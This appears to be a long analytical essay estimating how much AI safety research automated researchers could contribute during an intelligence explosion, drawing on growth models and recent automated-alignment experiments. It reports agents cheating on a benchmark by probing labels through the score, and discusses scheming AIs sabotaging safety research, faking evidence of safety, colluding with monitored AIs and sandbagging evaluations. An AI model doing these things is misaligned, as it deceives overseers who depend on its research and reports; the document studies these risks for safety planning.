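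A developer may not get to use the last two months, because people might lose control of the AIs before then or because it might take two months to test a finding and build it into the next system. The window would then effectively close after the sixth doubling. The next table shows the results for that case, for a smaller starting workforce, and for progress that immediately jumps to eight times today's pace, which is Davidson and Houlden's central guess.

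| Case | Window | Safety researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million researchers, nine doublings | 17 months | 44 million |
| 20 million, six doublings | 15 months | 12 million |
| 1 million, nine doublings | 17 months | 2.2 million |
| 1 million, six doublings | 15 months | 590,000 |
| 20 million, nine doublings, eight times faster from the start | 2 months | 5.5 million |

Losing an eighth of the calendar time reduces the labor by almost three quarters. The lowest figure in the table is still about 200 times the labor human safety researchers had done by 2025.

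The serial years are spread much more evenly. If the developer uses every efficiency gain to run more copies, and each copy runs at Greenblatt's figure of 40 times human speed, the 17 months contain 57 serial years, with fewer than seven in the last two months. A line of research that needs 20 serial years could start on the first day and finish within six months, when the safety staff would still be only two or three times its original size.

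The total also depends on an unstated assumption about C. At a 5% share, safety gets 44 million researcher-years only if capabilities research uses 19 times as much, or 836 million. The first doubling alone takes about 10 million. Today, fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI by Todd's estimate, and software efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, so a doubling takes fewer than 4,000 researcher-years. The calculation therefore assumes that the automated researchers need more than 2,500 times as much labor for the same improvement.

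The model builds this in by starting at today's pace despite a workforce thousands of times larger. Under the opposite assumption, that the first doubling takes no more labor than it takes people now, 20 million automated researchers would finish it in under two hours, which is absurd because no one could train a model that fast. Shortages of experiments and training time would presumably hold them back, and the 44 million figure depends on such shortages because they give the safety researchers more time to work. But if safety research runs into the same shortages, much of its labor will be wasted too. With C at its low extreme, and later doublings getting harder at the same rate as before, a 5% share would yield about 16,000 researcher-years.

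The same point applies to the cases with 1 million researchers. Keeping the window at 17 or 15 months in those cases means assuming that superintelligence takes a twentieth of the labor. If C stayed at 836 million and progress slowed in proportion, a workforce that started at 1 million would take almost 29 years, and safety would receive the full 44 million.

In one case from Ho and Whitfill's work, C goes far in the other direction. Limited computing power lowers the returns to research effort to about 0.46, and the workforce grows so slowly that safety gets only about 5 million researcher-years in the first 17 months. But reaching the same level of software takes more than 23 years, and by then safety has received more than 4 billion researcher-years.

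A developer that wants more safety labor than its usual share provides gains the most by stopping capabilities research late. After the sixth doubling, its whole workforce is equivalent to 1.28 billion researchers. If the developer then halted capabilities research, as in Finnveden's plan, and moved everyone to safety, that workforce would do as much safety work in nine days as a 5% share would have done in the final two months.

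## Parallel work, sequential time and experiments

In a total of 44 million researcher-years, the millionth researcher's work counts as much as the first's, but in practice the millionth adds much less. Some steps in research depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra workers can't start them sooner, and people who work on the same problem tend to have the same ideas. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), an essay by Greenblatt and Lifland, suggested that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

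### Steps that have to come in order

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in 2022 that the scarce resource in alignment is sequential time. His essay *A note about differential technological development* gives a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in projects of five years each. The other 100 form four lines of work that take 25 years each, and adding people doesn't shorten them. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, but bringing it two years closer would be fatal, even if doing so got all 900 years of parallel work done.

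Soares expects alignment to need long chains of sequential work because technical fields often form around subtly wrong concepts. A later generation learns the methods, finds a new angle and replaces the concepts. If alignment needs three such revisions, he argues, five years would hardly be enough, no matter how many people joined the field. Even 25 years seems fast to him. He expects the field to have a handful of years at most after the first rudimentary general AI.

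He has also written that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that having four times as many doesn't cut the time to a quarter. Each strong newcomer tends to follow a different intuition in a new direction. Suppose each direction takes between 20 and 60 years, with all lengths equally likely, and nobody can tell in advance which is shortest. One researcher would need 40 years on average. Ten researchers in ten directions would have a solution after about 24 years, and a thousand after just over 20, which is the minimum no matter how many researchers there are.

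Faster researchers could finish sequential work in less calendar time. At 40 times human speed, 20 years of thinking take six months, and one of Soares's 25-year lines of work takes seven and a half months. Three revisions of 25 years each would take almost two years. The 17-month window in the worked total contains 57 serial years at that speed, but only 21 to 43 at the lower speeds that Greenblatt's interview implied. The window is therefore probably long enough for one 25-year line of work but too short for three in a row. If progress ran eight times faster from the start, the window would contain only about seven serial years.

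People disagree about how much of alignment research is sequential. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide up, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that a very large number of engineers could help once somebody does. A third commenter thought a complete theory might be unnecessary, because if researchers have methods good enough for today's AIs, those AIs can help find methods for the next ones. That would shorten each step, but the steps would still have to come in order.

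### What a larger workforce adds

Economists usually describe the diminishing returns from parallel work with the exponent λ from the growth model. If the rate of progress is proportional to labor raised to the power λ, a workforce 1,000 times as large makes progress 1,000^λ times as fast.

| λ | Where the value comes from | Progress from 1,000 times the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | Fitted to AI research, used by Chan and colleagues | 16,000 times |
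| 1 | No discount | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for research in general | 180 times |
| 0.5 | A round number for illustration | 32 times |
| 0.4 | *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, as a harsh case | 16 times |
| 0.3 | Davidson and Houlden's middle value | 8 times |

Greenblatt believed that the 0.4 came from studies of software engineering and called it about the harshest penalty he had heard of. Davidson and Houlden's middle value is even harsher. None of these figures was measured on safety research.

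The discount applies to the number of workers, not to their speed. Suppose labor rises 1,000-fold because there are 25 times as many workers and each is 40 times as fast. At λ = 0.5, progress becomes 200 times faster, compared with 32 times if the whole increase came from adding workers, as long as the workers never have to wait for anything. This matters later in an intelligence explosion, because most forecasts have the number of AIs growing much faster than their speed. In the scenario that Davidson and Houlden cite, a developer goes from 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed to 30 million at 120 times. Its researcher-years per calendar year rise 4,000-fold, but progress rises only 126-fold at λ = 0.5 and 32-fold at λ = 0.3, ignoring that the later AIs are also smarter.

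The fitted value of λ is 1.40, and a value above 1 means that each new researcher makes the existing ones more productive. That might be true of a small, young field in which newcomers can specialize. But like the estimates of r, the fitted value may include gains that came from chips rather than people. It also gives absurd results for a very large workforce. Twenty million automated researchers would be at least 2,000 times the number of people now working on frontier AI. At λ = 1.40, progress would become about 42,000 times faster, and software would double in quality in under five minutes. The 17-month calculation avoids this only because it starts at today's pace.

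The exponent λ may not be constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers would take on the easily divided tasks first, so λ would fall as the workforce grew. An estimate of λ from a field of thousands of researchers would then be too high for a field of millions.

### A ceiling on useful workers

The economist Philip Trammell goes further in a July 2026 paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, arguing that a field can use only a limited amount of research labor at any given time. His summary of the paper, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026), compares research with manufacturing. A company that doubles all its workers and machines can at least make twice as much of everything, whereas a research group that doubles in size gains almost nothing by writing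 the same paper twice.

He gives the example of a factory that builds robots and wants to build them more cheaply. The factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the team. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

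Trammell calls tools of this kind parallelization technology. In his model, the useful research input is either the labor and equipment available or the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together, whichever is smaller. He thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, we can't tell from past data where the limit set by tools is, because research seldom reached it.

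The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual growth model holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

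A low ceiling would help safety if it held back only capabilities research. Nobody knows which field would reach its ceiling first, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question.

AIs should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. But copies of one model also share its biases. He writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. This is a problem for the reply to Soares, because the revisions Soares describes depend on newcomers who see the subject differently. A developer can quickly start a million new copies, but they may all find the same wrong concept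 natural. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

To locate the ceiling, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Researchers could also look back at past improvements to NanoGPT. If the improvements work independently, people could have found them all at once, but if each works only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in sequence.

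### Waiting for experiments and for people

Thinking faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner. An AI running at 40 times human speed could do ten years of human-speed thinking during a three-month run. Many of the computations in a run depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but can shorten each one only up to a point.

Even a little waiting uses up most of the advantage of speed. If a fraction f of a human project's time goes to waiting, AIs that think 40 times as fast finish the project

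*1 / (f + (1 − f)/40)*

times as fast as people would. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up only part of a process.

| Share of a human project spent waiting | Speedup at 40 times human speed | Human years of project work in 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 times | 57 |
| 1% | 29 times | 41 |
| 10% | 8 times | 12 |
| 25% | 3.7 times | 5 |
| 50% | 2 times | 3 |

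The table is too pessimistic for work that researchers can reorganize, for example by pursuing another idea while they wait. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* tries to judge how much this would help by imagining the reverse change, in which an AI company has the same total computing power as a normal one but a fifth of the staff, a fiftieth of the time, and no researcher better than today's median. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its time to match the slow company's progress. By analogy, a company with 50 times the staff of a normal one, all of them world-class and working 50 times as fast, should progress at least ten times faster. His best guess is 20 times faster, which is substantial but small relative to the 2,500-fold increase in labor.

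A commenter objected that the slow company would do badly mainly because its methods were designed for different conditions. If AI research had always had plentiful chips and little time, frontier training runs would already be far more parallel and might finish in a day. Researchers with abundant labor and scarce chips would likewise develop methods suited to those conditions, but they might not have time to do so in a short window.

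Chips for experiments would be very scarce at first. If OpenAI had used its 2025 chips as Greenblatt guessed a developer would, 9 million automated researchers would have shared about 660,000 chips for experiments, or one chip for every 14 researchers. If 5,000 human researchers had instead used half of OpenAI's chips for experiments, each would have had 110. Better software would reduce the compute needed for many experiments as the workforce grew, but experiments on the largest models would still need a lot of compute if those models kept getting larger.

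Theory is delayed least, because an AI can look for a proof, criticize an argument or check code without waiting for anything but other AIs. Soares considers theory the most sequential kind of work, so it gains a lot from faster AIs and little from more of them. Studies of how existing models behave benefit mainly from more AIs. Soares imagines a large army of people examining an AI's mind, and a developer could divide that job among a million copies of an AI if it had enough chips to run the model they were studying.

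Research that has to train large models or observe them for a long time is affected most. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* warns that some kinds of misalignment might emerge only at large scale or after an AI has been working for a long time, which would make them hard to test for directly. Safety researchers also can't test a method on a model that doesn't exist yet. In the 17-month calculation, the last three doublings of software quality take two months in total, so a three-month training experiment that began with the first of them would finish after superintelligence arrived.

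Human supervision also delays the research. An AI working at 40 times human speed produces 40 weeks of work every week, which somebody has to check. Redwood Research expects people to need at least a few months to make it safe to hand safety work over to AIs. During those months, it would make little difference whether the AIs could work 20 or 500 times as fast as people.

On the other hand, Redwood Research expects extra thinking, as opposed to extra computing power, to help efforts to make AIs fit for that handover more than it helps capabilities research. If so, a shortage of chips would slow capabilities research more than this safety work.

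### The totals after the discount

These discounts can be applied to the calculated total of 44 million researcher-years. That calculation starts with a safety staff equivalent to 1 million people. If each AI runs at 40 times human speed, that means 25,000 AIs, about 42 times the 600 people in the human field. Progress is initially 40 × 42^λ times as fast as in the human field, and it speeds up as the number of AIs doubles. The table gives the total over the nine doublings, in effective years of the human field's work.

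| λ | No waiting, so 40 times human speed | A tenth of project time spent waiting, so 8 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,400 | 290 |
| 0.3 | 360 | 73 |

The discounts together reduce the total by a factor of up to 1,000, but even the lowest figure is nearly eight times the 9.5 effective years that Greenblatt expected before deferable AI. However, the table assumes that the AIs' work is as good as people's and that extra workers never stop being useful. If safety research could never use more than the original 25,000 AIs, the 1,400 effective years would fall to about 370.

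The discount also reduces the importance of the last two months. Without it, 73% of the safety work arrives in those months. They contribute 41% of the progress at λ = 0.5 and only 27% at λ = 0.3, so a developer that loses them loses much less than it would without the discount. Moving the whole workforce to safety after the sixth doubling also has less effect. It would take 23 days at λ = 0.5, or 34 days at λ = 0.3, rather than nine days, to match what a 5% share would achieve in the final two months.

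Uncertainty about the size of the workforce also matters less. The estimated cost of a researcher-day varied by a factor of about 10,000, which becomes a factor of 100 in progress at λ = 0.5 and 16 at λ = 0.3. The second of Finnveden's two examples in *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* differs from the first only in having 100 times as many AIs. This would make progress only ten times faster at λ = 0.5 and four times faster at λ = 0.3, while doubling the length of the lead would still double the progress.

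## Which safety research AI can do, and how well

The effective years in the last table assume that automated researchers can do everything human safety researchers do. They will probably be much better at some parts of the job than at others, and then the slow parts hold back the rest. Suppose AI makes 60% of the field's work go 100 times faster and the other 40% only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole field speeds up by a factor of

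*1 / (0.6/100 + 0.4/2) ≈ 4.9*

or about five. Making the 60% instantaneous would raise the factor only to 5.0, while making the 40% go four times faster would raise it to 9.4. The sum assumes that safety needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If a large amount of the easy work could make up for some missing hard work, the result would be better. If AI can't do the hard part at all, though, even millions of researcher-years of the easy part won't supply it.

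### Kinds of safety research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its quality. What he calls "number go up" research is the easiest to judge, because researchers have an exact measure to improve. For example, a safety researcher might try to lower the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. Much other safety research resembles ordinary experimental science, where no single number measures success and people have to decide whether an experiment was good, how to interpret it and what to try next. Carlsmith thinks people have a strong record of judging such work in fields like physics and biology, where experiments and mathematics help to settle disagreements.

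Conceptual research has neither of these checks, and people can judge it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's examples from outside AI include philosophy and futurism. In AI safety, conceptual research includes working out how an AI could become dangerous, proposing methods that nobody can test yet, and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Researchers still disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so if an AI produced conceptual work at the level of a top expert, they might not recognize how good it was.

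Carlsmith isn't sure that conceptual research will be harder to automate. It doesn't have to wait for experiments, and in his 2025 essay he already found AI better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He worries mainly about checking the results. Conceptual research may therefore gain the most from fast AIs and also be the hardest for people to judge.

He expects the path to a safe superintelligence to require conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, mostly by doing far more of the experimental work they already do. Automated experimenters could then help with the rest. They could test methods of scalable oversight, in which people use AI help to evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone, and they could do a great deal of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Some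 conceptual questions also become experimental ones over time. Whether an AI would deceive the people training it was once a question for theorists, but researchers can now run experiments on it.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) divides the work by purpose instead. Empirical alignment research designs and runs experiments, taking the goal as given. Conceptual alignment research works out what the goal should be, how to reach it and how to measure progress. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by having AIs inspect its training data or supervise it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

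This division puts benchmark design under conceptual research. Experimenters usually design their own benchmarks today, often the hardest part of their work, but an AI could be excellent at raising benchmark scores and still be poor at designing benchmarks. Cotton-Barratt also thinks developers could become better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. They could then get a worse result by optimizing for the best available measure than by following their best judgment about how to train the system.

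He thinks the alignment problem is nearly solved if AIs can do conceptual research well, because they could then do much of the preparation for automating the other two types. If they can't, automated empirical and direct work might still keep AI safe enough to avoid a catastrophe for a while.

### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

The best evidence about AI's ability to do safety research comes from problems where progress can be measured with a score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude agents on a problem that stands in for people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. A small model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. The goal is for the larger model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. In the main test, the two models had to judge which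 of two chatbot answers was better.

The score is the "performance gap recovered". It is 0 if the larger model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the larger model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels, the larger model scores 0.5 if it is right 70% of the time after training on the teacher's labels.

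Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and scored 0.23. Anthropic reports that nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0.97 after five more days, working about 800 hours in total. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing used for training.

The agents had the advantage of starting with the researchers' code. They also worked more hours, since two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in only about 112. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some agents cheated, for example by changing one answer at a time to learn the correct labels from the score.

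How well the methods work outside the original experiment is a better guide to their value. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to data from mathematics and programming. Both worked on mathematics, but only the top-scoring one worked on programming. They also tried one method, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by only half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they didn't draw out the model's own judgments well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. Still, the quality term in the formula for total safety labor should reflect gains in the systems people actually use, and this test found no clear gain.

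The experiment also gives evidence on whether many copies of one model duplicate each other's work. Without guidance, the nine agents soon concentrated on a few approaches. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely described direction, the group improved faster and finished with a higher score. Copies of a model do seem to produce similar ideas, as Trammell warned, but in this case a short instruction was enough to get them to try different approaches.

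### Ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents the broader job of reducing ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train the fault out of a small model, tested them and shared the results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could work for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade copying the behavior of a stronger model or using benchmark data, and disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

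Each method was scored on the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result, averaged over three to five benchmarks. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

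The size of the agents' lead over human researchers is less clear. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But it also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean the best human proposal closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, whereas the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

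Each agent used about $4 of AI an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Eight hours of an agent's work cost $32, not counting the chips for training. That is about a tenth of the $300 or more per agent-workday at OpenAI in August 2026, and is within the range implied by Epoch AI's token counts. For research that aims to raise a score, the lower estimates of the cost of a researcher-day already look realistic.

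The agents' methods also worked on new tests. For all ten faults, the leading method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly appeared in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to draw out bad behavior. These tests are good evidence that the methods changed the models' behavior, though an original model with no special training is a weak baseline.

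One test came closer to what a developer would need during an intelligence explosion, when each AI might have to help align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

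This doesn't mean 60 hours of AI labor nearly replaced Anthropic's alignment training, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten faults. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether improvements from their methods would last through a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Most of the agents' methods were variations on published ones, and 98% of those for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although loose directions had helped in the earlier experiment. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected any proposal that wasn't novel enough. The winning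 methods from these runs scored as more original than the human ideas. On the Petri audit, one did much better than the method from an ordinary run and the other did worse.

The half-hour training runs were important to the agents' success because they let the agents try hundreds of ideas. Agents could test far fewer ideas against failures that take days to appear. In 17 months, one agent could run about 25,000 half-hour experiments in sequence, but only about 170 three-day ones. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Other failures may be so new or so rare that nobody has built a benchmark for them, so the agents would have no score to improve.

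### Research without a score

Agents are much less reliable outside experiments built around a benchmark. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
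| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | Not stated | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | Not stated | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better task selection could explain part of the improvement. Monitoring a training run resembles some of what Cotton-Barratt calls direct alignment work, so the 79% is encouraging, although noticing a technical fault is easier than noticing that an AI is hiding something.

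A success rate of 46% can still leave people with most of the work. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes, and the person redoes every failed task from scratch. Each task then takes the person nearly two hours on average, so the work goes about 1.5 times faster. At March's rate of 23%, it goes only 1.1 times faster. Even if agents never failed, the 20-minute checks would limit the speedup to nine times.

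*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' research judgment. The researchers said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

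*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment more directly. Agents were given the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The agents proposed some directions the reviewers found impressive, but quickly abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the human experts later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

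Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A commenter pointed out that some of the failures, such as poor use of time and money, might come from the software that managed the agents, which developers could improve without a better model. But the result fits the rest of the evidence, which shows that agents do well when they get a score within an hour showing whether an idea has worked, and badly when they have to decide for themselves whether it is worth pursuing.

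### The order of automation

Capabilities research has many metrics to improve, so AI may automate it before safety research. The window would then open while AI could do only part of a safety researcher's job. Cotton-Barratt expects automated capabilities researchers to be able to do empirical alignment research too, but automated conceptual research could come much later.

Suppose that in the 17-month calculation AIs can't do useful conceptual research until software quality has doubled three times, 10.5 months after the window opens. The delay would remove only 6% of the window's researcher-years, but at 40 times human speed it would remove 35 of the 57 serial years. If Soares is right that theory is the most sequential part of alignment, losing those years would hurt conceptual research more than other alignment work.

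A 2026 forecast ranks areas of research by how soon AI would make them ten times faster. Its author scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining personal judgments with ratings from three AI chatbots. The two factors with the most weight were how clearly researchers can tell that they have succeeded and how little computing power limits the work. A higher total means AI should speed up the area sooner.

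| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software for running agents | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Producing and selecting data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Training after the main run | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Algorithms for the main training run | 5.37 |
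| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

Within safety research, the ranking roughly matches what the experiments would suggest, with engineering-heavy work near the top and theory at the bottom. The gap between the average scores for safety and capabilities research is less certain. Capabilities research has clearer feedback, but safety research depends less on computing power, and these two differences almost cancel out in the scoring. The remaining gap comes mainly from factors with less weight, such as the need for new insights, companies' commercial incentives and the risk that a scheming AI would sabotage safety work.

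The author spent about a week on the forecast and warned that it was sensitive to the weights. Slightly more than doubling the weight on computing power would make the two averages equal. A larger weight would be reasonable for the start of an intelligence explosion, when millions of automated researchers would share a limited number of chips.

### Preparing before the window opens

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that safety researchers should start automating their work now. He distinguishes automating a pipeline, where AI carries out a procedure people designed, from automating research, where AI also supplies the ideas. When he wrote, he thought AI could already run many safety pipelines, but he was much more skeptical that it could do research.

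AI agents could help with red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. People could design the attack methods and have thousands of agents apply them continuously. Agents could later invent new methods. Similarly, once interpretability researchers have answered a conceptual question, they could have AI label the features they find inside a model and check whether the labels are right.

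Hobbhahn wants developers to be able to plug each new model into these pipelines and get a safety benefit right away. Suppose a developer plans to use new models to monitor other AIs for harmful actions. Before a model is ready, the developer prepares tests of whether it colludes with the AIs it monitors and whether it deliberately performs badly on evaluations. Once the model is ready, the developer runs the tests and, if the model passes, starts using it as a monitor.

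This preparation would matter most near the end of the window. In the 17-month calculation, the last three doublings take about 26, 20 and 15 days. If each doubling brought a new model and safety researchers needed two weeks to adapt their tools to it, they would spend about two thirds of those two months working with an outdated model.

Some preparation would also take a long time however capable the AIs were. Hobbhahn's examples are improving physical security, changing an organization's habits and persuading a company to reserve computing power for large safety experiments. He also suggests that researchers write detailed project proposals in advance, because ideas for good projects may become scarce once AI can carry them out cheaply. Such proposals work better for research that many agents can do in parallel than for research in which each project depends on the last.

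He expects that AIs as good as top safety researchers will make almost all of this early work obsolete. He still wants a head start of at least a few months, so that each AI can help make the next one safer.

Deciding how to measure success may be the preparation that is hardest to leave to AI. Hobbhahn imagines people having to choose among thousands of proposals from automated researchers, with little time to understand any of them. The people choosing would need accurate measures that an AI can't easily game. Wen and colleagues likewise think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They worked hard to make their own tests resistant to cheating, but their agents still cheated in ways none of them had predicted.

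## Whether the labor can be trusted

Wen and colleagues caught their agents cheating because the task had a score they could check. Much safety research has no such score, so a wrong result might go unnoticed. An AI's work can mislead people because the AI makes honest mistakes, because training has taught it to please whoever judges the work, or because it is scheming and sabotages the work. These three causes have very different effects on the total amount of safety research that could be done.

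### Mistakes, pleasing work and sabotage

Honest mistakes reduce the amount of sound research. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 results are wrong, and checking a result takes a fifth as long as producing it. If the checks catch every mistake, the developer gets 700 sound results for effort that would have produced 1,200 if none were wrong and none needed checking, or 58% as many. The total in the worked example falls from 44 million researcher-years to about 26 million. This reduction is small compared with the discounts for parallel work and waiting, which reduced the total by a factor of up to 1,000.

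Work shaped to please its reviewers is a worse problem than work with ordinary mistakes, because the developer can't tell how much to discount it. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of ordinary mistakes. They pass 760 of the 1,000 results, and 60 of those (8%) are wrong. Now suppose that training on the reviewers' verdicts teaches the AI to avoid the mistakes they notice, but it still makes as many mistakes as before, all of a kind they catch only 20% of the time. They pass 940 results, of which 240 (26%) are wrong. The developer thinks the research has improved because the pass rate has risen from 76% to 94%. Real training would probably eliminate some mistakes, so the result would be less bad than this, but the pass rate wouldn't show by how much.

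Sabotage can make the labor worth less than nothing. If a scheming AI merely holds back its best ideas, the developer loses some work. If it produces false evidence that the next AI is safe, the developer may build something it would otherwise have left alone. Let *V* be the value of the research if the AI is honest, *L* the harm if it is sabotaging the work, and *p* the chance that it is doing so. The expected value is

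*(1 − p)V − pL*

which is negative if L is more than (1 − p)/p times V. At p = 15%, the harm has to be almost six times the value of honest work, but at 40% it only has to be 1.5 times. Running more copies of the same AI doesn't improve these odds.

L depends on what the developer would have done without the research. If it was going to build the next AI anyway, false reassurance changes little and the labor is mostly wasted. If it would have stopped, false reassurance is disastrous. The harm could also grow with each generation of AI. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned AI helps train a successor that is also misaligned and more capable.

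### False confidence without scheming

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that a developer could reach the same disaster with AIs that aren't scheming.

They imagine a research program that proceeds through a series of AIs. People first confirm that Agent 0 isn't scheming. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on aligning Agent 1, which is somewhat more capable. If the evidence that Agent 1 isn't scheming is good enough, the developer deploys it to work on aligning Agent 2. The process continues up to superintelligence, with people handing over more of the research each time. They hope each step up in capability is small enough for one agent to work out how to align the next.

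Each round has to end with an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues call an "overall safety assessment". It might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgment. The estimate has to show low risk and be calibrated, so that about 99 in 100 agents given a 99% chance of being safe are safe. If the next agent will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the agent after that one.

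Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the case where the program fails but the developer believes it has succeeded. They set aside two other ways it could fail, which are that Agent 0 was scheming after all, or that nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case the developer at least knows that it has failed.

Their argument depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A developer can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge what the results imply about the powerful AI and combine many uncertain results into one probability. Both are fuzzy tasks, and if people judge them badly, AIs that learn from those people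 will do them badly too.

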